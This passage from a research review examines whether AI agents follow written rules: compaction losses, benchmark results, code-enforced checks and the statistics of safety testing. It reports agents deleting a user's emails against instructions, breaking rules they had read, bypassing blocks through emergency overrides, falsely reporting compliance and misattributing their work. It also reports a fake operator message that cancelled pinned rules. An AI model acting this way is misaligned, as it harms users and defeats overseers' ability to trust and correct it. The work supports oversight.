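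Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next compaction. That is far better than Wang's figure, but the losses were uneven. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The email ban belongs to the second group. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but it would find no reminder of a ban there. Task scores hardly changed with the frequency of compaction for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to judge. A company that only monitors whether the work gets done would probably not notice that a rule had been lost.

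A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In the study by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't have started it. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 tests with five models, and no model proposed a forbidden action, even in the tests where the rule was missing or damaged. The final requests probably explain much of the difference from Chen's results. Santos-Grueiro used neutral requests, along the lines of "resolve the ticket", while Chen's asked for what the rule prohibited. The harm a lost rule does in practice will depend on how often users or tasks push toward what it forbids.

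### Cases in deployed agents

The best-known case comes from Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to, but it started deleting emails anyway. In a post that Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that her inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her instruction.

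The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to Yue and doesn't confirm it independently. Yue had doubts too. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new messages telling it to stop. Those messages may have reached the context late, or the model may have disregarded them.

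Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an open-weight model and a simulated inbox. The agent never deleted anything without permission in 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 of those 100 sessions, and the agent made unauthorized deletions in 28 of the 75 (37%), close to Chen's 38%. It did so in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. The sessions came from only 20 random starting points, each continued in five ways, so the figures are less precise than 100 separate trials would give. Still, the experiment shows that Yue's explanation is at least realistic.

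Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They classified 28 as involving an instruction that compaction had removed and 38 as involving one that the model ignored, with some reports in both groups. Public reports can't give a rate, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model might stop ignoring instructions but still couldn't follow one that was no longer in its context.

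### Putting the rule back

Chen's remedy is to re-insert the rule, since its absence causes the violations. The scaffold keeps the rules in a separate store, copies them word for word into the context after every compaction, and checks that they are there. This "Constraint Pinning" takes about 47 tokens each time, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. Agents with a pinned rule also completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary context, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

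Pinning has limits. Chen found that violations rose to 17% when a recent message posed as an operator's update and claimed to cancel the pinned rules. Labeling the rules as impossible to override from within the conversation reduced this only to 10%. The model can't reliably tell genuine updates from fake ones when both arrive as text in the context, so Chen concludes that real changes need a separate, trusted channel. Pinning also works only for rules that someone can quote, not for understandings that were never spelled out. Finally, an agent can disobey a rule that is in its context. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions after the user restated the instruction.

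Someone or something also has to pick out which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small language model that reads each user message and adds any constraint to a list. With the list added to the context, models chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of two-option questions, up from about 54%, which is hardly better than guessing. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints, and the rest did not have this protection.

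A list of rules can be too long for the available space. In 25 of the 48 overloaded cases Santos-Grueiro tested, a scaffold meant to re-insert every applicable rule continued without warning with an incomplete set. Checking beforehand whether all the rules fit, and stopping if they didn't, prevented this in every case, but the agent did no work in those 25 cases until someone shortened the list or made room.

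### What to log

For every consequential action, such as sending, deleting, paying or publishing, the scaffold should save the complete text that went to the model, together with the resulting tool call. An auditor can then check whether the email rule was in the model's context when a certain message went out. The version history of the rules file shows only what the model should have received. The saved text shows whether the rule failed to reach the model, or reached it and the model didn't follow it. In the second case, re-inserting the rule won't help much.

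The scaffold has to save the text at the last step before it goes to the model. By xAI's account, other code added lines to Grok's prompt in July 2025, and a log from any earlier step would have missed them. When the vendor's servers compact the history, the company can keep a full log only if the vendor returns the summary. An email agent's logs will also contain a lot of private mail, so the company needs to restrict who can read them.

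When the scaffold re-inserts rules word for word, a program can search the saved text for the exact sentence. Summaries reword rules, so an exact search can miss a rule that is still there. Chen used both a keyword search and a language-model judge to decide whether a rule had survived, and the two disagreed in 17% of episodes. For pinned rules, the scaffold can run the exact search before it executes a tool call and block the call if the sentence is missing.

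## Experiments on whether agents obey written rules

The email ban is text in the context, and the model's weights determine what the model does with it. The ban will stop most outside mail if training has given the model a strong tendency to follow instructions, but it will stop less if the model has a stronger tendency to finish whatever job it is doing. Even version A of the email agent therefore depends on a trained, general habit of obeying instructions, and nobody can tell how strong that habit is by reading the rules file.

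Rules that code enforces outside the model don't depend on the model's tendency to obey written rules. In experiments from 2026, that obedience ranged from almost none to almost complete, and a few of the experiments also tested enforcement in code.

### Bans on AI contributions

Many open-source software projects accept proposed changes from anyone, and some now restrict changes written by AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow these restrictions. Using 106 bug reports from 49 projects, the researchers gave each agent a report, the code and the project's rules. They asked the agent to write a fix and a description of it, as if submitting both. Some projects banned AI contributions, so an agent following the rules had to refuse. Others required the agent to disclose that an AI did the work, run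 certain checks, or leave a step to a human.

The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%), so in most cases the rule never reached the model. To separate failure to read the rule from disobedience, Yang and colleagues also pasted the exact clause into AGENTS.md, which the agents load automatically. In another condition, the researchers let the agent finish, then sent one message that named the broken clause and asked for a correction. The table shows the lowest and highest compliance rates among four agents.

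| Rule | Unaided | Clause in AGENTS.md | Failures corrected after one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | not measured | 0–33% |

Agents with the ban in their context went ahead nearly every time. But GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs when AGENTS.md contained the ban, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 after the message, so the claim in the paper's abstract that agents never refused under any condition is slightly too strong.

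Yang and colleagues suggest that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that undo it. That fits the follow-up message, which arrived when the fix was complete. It fits the quoted clause less well, because the agent had the clause before there was any work to undo. A simpler explanation for both results is that a ban prevents the agent from doing what the user asked, while a disclosure only adds a line. Authority may matter too, since the user asked for the fix and the ban came from strangers who run the project. A company has more authority over its own email agent, so these figures probably underestimate how often that agent would obey.

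Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and the DeepSeek agent sometimes signed their work as Claude, a competitor's model. A script that checked only for the presence of a disclosure would have wrongly passed these submissions.

### Rules that agents read and then broke

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios set in seven invented organizations. In each one, a user assigns a task and leaves, and the agent cannot finish it without breaking a rule. The agent might have to release a payment that lacks a signature, or delete mailboxes that the organization has to keep for a lawsuit. The rule appears either in an internal document that the task refers to or in the user's instruction. Afterwards, a program checks whether the agent changed the protected item.

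Twelve open models did each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure was an instruction to complete the task, plus up to six automatic messages telling the agent to continue when it stopped early. The table gives the average share of runs with a violation.

| Where the rule appears | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

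Agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it. In 98.3% of the 1,016 violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used one of the organization's work tools. A language model examined 98 of those runs and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting.

In one run, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had one. The written procedure allowed a special payment method only for re-sending money that a bank had returned. Gemma 4 12B stopped twice, and each time an automatic message prompted it to continue. It then noted the restriction in its reasoning, used the special method anyway, and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the rule in the instruction, the same model held out through six such messages.

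Of 178 violations that the judging model classified, 37 were not deliberate and happened when an agent ran a command as a test or by mistake. In 60 of the 178, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied, so asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a poor check.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents follow rules more often when the rules come from the user. That is probably part of the explanation, but the user's instruction also named the items the rule covered, whereas an agent given the rule in a document had to work out from its tools whether the rule applied. A rules file that the scaffold loads at the start of every session doesn't quite match either setup, so the email rule's violation rate could be close to either figure.

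The averages also combine two distinct groups of models. Without pressure, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. Under pressure, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, even though the models had the same documents, tasks and scaffold.

### Rules that a model lacks the facts to apply

An agent may also break a rule because it can't tell that the rule applies. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested five models on 60 requests that looked routine but would break company policy if carried out. In one, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a "Team Reference Sheet" that only personnel staff and managers may see, but nothing visible to the agent marks it as restricted.

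When Wu and Gong used a prompt that told the models to be fast and proactive, the models violated policy in 286 of 300 cases (95.3%). Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced violations to 122 of 300 (40.7%). With those rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still violated policy in 25% of cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

A written rule can evidently change behavior a great deal. The remaining 40.7% is not a rate of disobedience, because the facts about each file and person stayed hidden, so a model that intended to obey could still share the wrong sheet. Some of the improvement must also have come from models being more careful in general. The email ban is easier to apply because the address is in the tool call, but "Never send confidential files to partners" has the same difficulty as the onboarding folder unless someone has labeled the files.

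### Wording, length and position

Rules that are easy to apply allow a cleaner test of wording. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. The agent had to put the comment "# @tracked" in every Python function it wrote or changed. They phrased the rule in four ways, tried each phrasing three times per task, and counted a session as compliant only if every function had the comment.

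| Wording | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment..." | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a function, add..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a function without..." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four sentences ask for the same thing. Changing "Add" to "Never ... without" cut Claude Sonnet 5's compliance from 71.6% to 17.3% but made no statistically reliable difference for Claude Opus 5. Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b and hurt Sonnet 5, so advice on how to phrase rules may not carry over between models. Tsuchida and colleagues used only one sentence per style, so other differences between the sentences, such as length, could explain part of a gap. The two open-weight models also ran in a different scaffold from the Claude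 models, which may have contributed to their low scores.

The layout of the file seems to matter less. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a nearly identical rule and checked 16,050 functions. Without the rule, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so the text was necessary. With the rule, compliance on Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 lines or 500, and between 62% and 68% wherever the rule appeared in a 250-line file. Splitting the material across several files had no detectable effect. Compliance was 64.1% when a second file contradicted the rule and 63.7% when it didn't. The experiment could have missed effects of a few percentage points.

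The task made a much larger difference. Compliance ranged from 45.1% when the agent had to rework an existing sidebar to 84.4% when it had to build a button. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with each additional function lowering the odds by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, a model that starts at 75% would be at about 63% ten functions later. McMillan noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and it varied by task. One task showed no steady decline. In another, which involved building an analytics page, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onward, even though a context log would have shown the rule in place throughout.

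### Rules about manner

Companies also write rules about how an agent should behave toward people, and compliance with these is harder to score than a missing comment. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and guided young adults through four days of thinking about their careers. Two people agreed on a coding scheme. Language models that had been tested against their judgments then labeled all 17,930 conversation turns from two studies with different system prompts.

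In the second study, the prompt limited replies to one or two sentences, and 72% of replies complied. The scripted ending appeared in 98% of sessions. The prompt told the chatbot not to validate everything the user said, yet the chatbot praised or reassured the user in 51.7% of its turns. It was also supposed to ask gently challenging questions, but only 1.2% of its turns contained a challenge, compared with 1.1% in the first study, whose prompt didn't include that instruction.

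Nepal and colleagues conclude that the chatbot followed only rules that could be checked from its output. However, it also broke some of those rules. The first prompt allowed one question at a time, but 39% of turns had more. It also required at least fifteen responses from the user, but only 7% of sessions reached that number. At least one rule about manner did have some effect, since validation fell from 84% of turns under the first prompt's milder wording to 52% under the second's. The participants also differed between the studies, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

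Nobody would have noticed the missing challenges without labeling the conversations, which complicates verification. An agent that breaks the email ban leaves an outside address in a log, but someone has to read and judge ordinary-looking text to tell whether an agent broke a rule against embarrassing customers.

### Rules enforced by code

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tried to compare a rules file directly with a filter outside the model. Three coding agents worked on small programming tasks that offered forbidden shortcuts. For example, a service might reject a request while its documentation mentioned an old route marked "do not use", or a file might contain an instruction to send the agent's access token to a given address. The filter sat in front of the mock service and checked every request against a fixed list of forbidden ones.

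Agents behind the filter tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the filter blocked all 11 of their requests. All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, but the filter would have treated any other agent's requests the same way. The argument about written rules doesn't apply to the filter, because its blocking doesn't depend on a model's willingness to obey.

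Because of an error in the experiment script, agents with the rules file always worked behind the filter at these boundaries, so Dhuri could not measure what the file would have prevented on its own. Agents with a neutral file and no filter got a forbidden request through to the service in 7 of 45 runs. The rules file may have had some effect. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found, and in the five runs with it, that token never reached the service. Five runs are too few to settle the matter, and the evidence doesn't quite support calling the file mere advice.

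*ContextCov* (2026) turns the existing rules in an instruction file into code. A program splits the file into separate constraints and keeps the headings that give each one its context. A language model then rewrites each constraint so that it makes sense on its own. The system sorts the rewritten constraints into four types and generates a Python check for each. While the agent works, these checks intercept its commands and file edits, and a violation returns an error that the agent can use to correct itself.

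When the rule is only in the prompt, the model has to recall it at the right moment and follow it. A compiled check applies to every command it intercepts, including those late in a session, when the model's compliance may have dropped. Someone still has to confirm that the check does what was intended, because if an editor weakens the English rule, a faithful translation will produce a weaker check.

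Some checks need facts that neither the model nor the tool call contains. Wu and Gong built Sentinel, a system with access to a database of people, documents and permissions. Before an action takes effect, Sentinel computes what the action would change and tests the result against seven conditions, for example that no restricted document reaches someone outside its audience. Its verdicts on recorded sessions agreed with human reviewers 93.0% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a filter that only looked for suspicious text. But even with a complete database, it failed to block 37 of 304 violations. Most of these were cases that its conditions did not fully cover, and the others came from actions its designers had not anticipated.

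Tools that enforce a rule can also leave the final decision to the model. In *Unfinished-Bench*, many tools blocked the forbidden action but offered an emergency override, and only a written rule limited when an agent could use it. In 52 of the 178 classified violations, the agent hit the block and then used the override. One agent tried to sign under a colleague's name, got an error, and released 14 orders through the emergency override.

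### Why some experiments find no violations

Several differences between the experiments can explain why these failure rates are higher than in Chen's "Governance Decay" study, in which no model broke a rule that was fully visible.

Chen's rules mostly banned one recognizable action, and the agent had to get a single tool call right. The comment rule requires an extra step in every function, so a model can fail by accidentally omitting that step. The office tasks in *Unfinished-Bench* took a median of 22 tool calls without pressure and 41 with it, which gave an agent many more chances to make a mistake.

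Obeying a rule also requires agents to give up more of their work in some settings than in others. Chen's agents could obey by declining one request at the end of a session. An agent that respects a ban on AI contributions has to give up the entire job, and one that follows an *Unfinished-Bench* rule has to leave its task incomplete. When Lee and colleagues increased the pressure to finish, violations rose in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position.

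The range from 1.0% to 89.7% shows that the choice of model matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke a visible rule in Chen's experiment, yet in the study by Yang and colleagues it refused in none of 30 runs, even though its AGENTS.md file contained the ban. The two studies used different scaffolds and differed in how much the agent gave up by obeying.

A compliance rate therefore applies only to the combination of rule, task, scaffold and model tested. Chen's finding of zero violations suggests that a model can reliably decline a plain request to email an outsider. It is much weaker evidence that an agent would refuse after spending an hour on a support ticket that it can close only by emailing the customer.

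### Weakening that a diff doesn't reveal

These results show that weakening a rule is harder to detect than the earlier comparison of rule files suggested. Changing "Add the comment" to "Never add or modify a function without the comment" could lower Sonnet 5's compliance by more than 50 percentage points. A reviewer reading the diff would see a harmless or even stricter rewording, and a solver comparing formal versions of the two sentences would find that they require the same thing.

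Replacing the model can make an agent less likely to follow a rule, even if the rule's text stays the same. McMillan measured 67.7% compliance for Sonnet 4.6 and 54.9% for Opus 4.6 with the same configuration file and the same version of Claude Code. Checking the rules file with a diff or a hash would not detect this change.

A new model may also interpret the same rule differently. One line in Dhuri's rules file required certain operations to check a key so that a repeated request would not take effect twice. Another required agents to do exactly what the task specified. Three agents followed the task, while OpenAI's Codex CLI added the key requirement to operations that the task had not named. Its score on hidden tests of the finished programs fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Codex's interpretation was defensible because the file also required agents to choose the strictest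 interpretation when in doubt. Testing the file with any of the other three agents would not have revealed this problem.

Text elsewhere in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Unfinished-Bench*, about half of the added violations occurred before any automatic message arrived, when the only pressure came from the opening instructions to finish the task. Someone could add a similar instruction to an email agent's system prompt to stop it from giving up too early. The email rule would still be intact in its own file, and a reviewer would have little reason to connect it with the new instruction.

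When a company approves a written rule, it should therefore record the model version, the scaffold and the rest of the prompt along with the rule's text and its measured compliance rate. If the model version, scaffold or rest of the prompt changes, the old rate no longer counts as evidence, even if the rules file is identical.

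## What a count of test results can prove

Suppose an engineer sends the email agent 520 different requests to mail an outsider, and the agent refuses every one. The agent may never break the rule, but an agent that breaks it once in every 300 requests would still have about an 18% chance of refusing all 520. The engineer can't tell from the results which kind of agent this is. The results can rule out failure rates above a certain level, and fairly simple formulas give the number of tests needed to do that or to detect an increase in the rate.

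### Perfect scores

Let p be the agent's failure rate, meaning the probability that it breaks the rule in any one test. It passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, so that passing one makes it no more or less likely to pass the next, the chance of passing all n is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests. A model that fails one time in 1,000 would get a perfect score on it 73% of the time, since 0.999^313 ≈ 0.73. The table gives the chance of a perfect score for other failure rates and test sizes.

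| Failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

To get an upper bound from a perfect score, the engineer looks for the failure rate at which such a score would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

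The 3 in this approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 520 refusals out of 520, the bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests. After ten refusals out of ten, it is 26%, so that test provides very little evidence about whether a rule holds the required 99% of the time.

The "95%" in a 95% upper bound describes the method. An agent with a true failure rate above 0.57% would pass all 520 tests less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's failure rate is below 0.57%, which would also depend on what the engineer had reason to believe before testing.

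Showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. Any failure during testing raises the number of tests needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which is about certifying trained control programs, gives the numbers for showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

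The engineer has to pick one of those plans in advance. Suppose she plans 45 tests, sees one failure and extends the run to 77. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would then pass about 14.5% of the time instead of the intended 10%, because it gets a second chance. Some methods stay valid whenever the tester stops, but they need somewhat more tests.

### When a perfect score is strong evidence

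An upper bound doesn't say how much a result should change anyone's mind. Kaur approaches that by comparing two hypotheses. Either the agent has an elevated failure rate, p_u, or it has an acceptable one, p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a perfect score it is

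Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the odds of an elevated rate before the test by Λ gives the odds after it. If Λ is 1, the result is no evidence either way, and if Λ is near 0, the result is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

Suppose an agent passes 520 tests without a failure. If the choice is between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is about 0.07, and someone who started with even odds should now think the acceptable rate is about 14 times as likely as the elevated one. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability of the elevated rate drops only from 50% to about 44%. An agent with either of these lower rates would probably pass all 520 tests, so passing does little to distinguish them.

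Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 tests if the elevated rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. If a company can run at most 100,000 tests, even a perfect score cannot halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

How far the odds should fall depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds start out even, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold reduction. That takes 915 tests at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

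By the same calculation, a single failure can be evidence for either the elevated rate or the acceptable one, depending on which rates are compared. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, one failure in 520 tests is mild evidence for the elevated rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, it is evidence for the acceptable rate, because an agent at 1% would fail about five times on average. The failure also proves that the agent can leak, which a perfect score could not have ruled out.

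### Better tests instead of more tests

The formula also works for tests other than fixed lists of prompts. Kaur replaces p_u and p_s with the chances that a test breaks an unsafe model and a safe one. Suppose a skilled attacker's campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe models 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails to break the model, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If fixed prompts draw failures from unsafe models 0.1% of the time and from safe models 0.05% of the time, it would take about 4,400 of them without a failure to reach the same Λ. But if the campaign also broke safe models 85% of the time, its failure would give a Λ of 0.67, which is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. A whole campaign counts as one test even if it contains a hundred messages, because the attacker bases each message on the replies so far.

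A company can measure how well its tests detect a missing constraint by running them on a copy of the agent that lacks it. For version A, the company would delete the line about outside mail, and for version B, it would use the model from before the fine-tuning. In Chen's "Governance Decay" experiment, models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes. At that rate, an agent without the rule would pass five tests in a row only about 4% of the time (0.53^5). A few ordinary-looking requests can therefore reveal that a rule is missing, but a model might refuse requests with suspicious attachments even without the rule, so a thousand of those may not reveal it. The 47% is an average over several models and rules, so each company would need to measure its own rate.

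### Why weakening takes more tests

A weakened rule is harder to detect because an agent with the intact rule sometimes fails too. Say the email agent normally fails 1% of the time, and the company wants to catch an update that raises this to 2%. If the company required a perfect score on 149 tests, the weakened agent would pass only 5% of the time. But the intact agent would fall short of a perfect score 78% of the time, so false alarms would be common.

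So the company has to compare two failure rates, and chance affects both measurements. The approximate number of independent tests for each version is

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. Setting z_α to 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed. Setting z_β to 0.842 gives the comparison 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real increase to p₂. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 1,800.

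| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Tests per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 80 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 18,500 |

The company therefore needs few tests to detect the fall in refusals from 99% to 90% in the earlier example. It needs many more to detect a doubling of a low failure rate, and even with 1,800 tests on each version it would miss one doubling in five.

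Existing benchmarks are too small to show reliably that one version is safer than another. Kaur asked how often eight of them would detect a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, which takes 3,679 prompts per version. None would detect it 80% of the time, and AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, would detect it 22.6% of the time. A perfect score on AdvBench is still good evidence against a 1% failure rate.

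The company can run fewer tests if a long test record has already established that the old version fails 1% of the time. It then only has to test the new version, and about 800 tests are enough to detect a rise to 2%. The record has to come from the same tests, scored in the same way.

Another way to compare the versions before and after an update is to give both the same prompts and count only those on which they disagree, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes. If the update changed nothing, either version is equally likely to be the one that failed in each disagreement. The test therefore calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed when the two versions tend to fail on the same ones. If the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed on, plus an equal number of others,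 about 670 prompts can replace the 1,800 per version needed without pairing. If their failures are unrelated, pairing saves almost no prompts.

An unchanged model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran the same prompts with the model always choosing its most likely next token, which should in theory produce the same answer every time. Only 12% to 58% of the responses, depending on the model, were identical. Servers process requests in changing batches, which alters tiny rounding errors, and one different token can change the rest of an answer. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts on whether a model had refused also changed. These changes nearly canceled out overall, but they could easily hide a real increase of one percentage point.

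### Asking the same question again

In normal use, a model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same request can therefore be refused one time and answered the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer).

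For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single run matched the majority verdict. It matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. But the majority verdict is a lenient standard for safety. If the model refuses a request 17 times and answers it three times, the request counts as refused, and a single run that produces one of the three answers counts as a mistake.

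Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran about 225 prompts on four models. With three runs per prompt, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures. Estimates for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 runs, and models with similar benchmark scores differed in failure rate by up to a factor of two. Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs systematically underestimates risk. That is true of the number of prompts that can fail, but not of the average failure rate. One run on each of many prompts gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of that average, though it doesn't reveal which prompts are unreliable.

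With enough repetition, most prompts may fail at least once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues ran each StrongREJECT request 10,000 times without trying to get around the model's training. For Llama 3.1 8B, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer when the model gave only its most likely answer, and 74.0% produced at least one over 10,000 runs. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

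An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and with this many answers per request, even a tiny error rate matters. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for about 63% of the requests even if the model never produced any. Some of the 74.0% may therefore be due to the judge's errors.

Agents show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of the test setups when each ran once and in 11% when each ran ten times. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 23% to 51%. If every setup had the same 3% chance of failure per run, about 26% would have failed at least once in ten runs, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures must be concentrated in a minority of setups.

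Because of that concentration, ten runs of one request provide less information about the average failure rate than one run each of ten different requests. Repeating a request is worthwhile if the agent will receive it again and again, for example from a nightly job or from an attacker who keeps retrying.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

Some methods get more information from each test than a pass or a fail. Most of them need the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs, which some companies that buy a model from a vendor won't have.

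Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity along the refusal direction so that it would refuse less often. The unsafe version produces harmful answers often, and the researchers then correct for having made them more likely:

estimated risk = average of h(x) × p_target(x) / p_unsafe(x)

In this formula, x is an answer from the unsafe version, h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and the fraction is the real model's probability of producing x divided by the unsafe version's. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the real model than from the unsafe version, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate risks of that size from 500 answers, and in general they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than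 plain counting.

The method can miss a type of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces, even if the real model does produce it. It also estimates the risk for only one exact wording at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. However, they could use estimates from many requests to predict the average and worst risk on new ones.

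In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted how bad the worst request will be when a model receives far more requests than the testers tried. They measured the probability p that each test request would produce the unwanted behavior and kept the ten highest values. Extreme values like these tend to lie on a straight line when they are rescaled to −log(−log p) and plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of requests.

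Jones and colleagues tested this on versions of two Claude models from 2024. They used at most 1,000 requests to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Because the forecast rests on ten values, it is sensitive to which requests were in the test. It also assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that attackers don't adapt.

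*SCARCE* (2026) builds on an older engineering technique that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-100,000 failure might be split into five steps that each happen one time in ten, and a tester can measure each step with a moderate number of samples. The older technique needs about 100,000 samples for such a failure, compared with 10 million for plain sampling, but it also needs a measure of how close a harmless answer came to being harmful. *SCARCE* learns this measure, which experts used to design by hand, from data, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how good the learned measure is.

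It is also possible to guarantee a minimum for a model's risk, but not a maximum. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat all the answers a model could give to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Their program searches the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The model's true risk on that prompt is at least that sum, because the program may miss harmful branches but can't count one twice.

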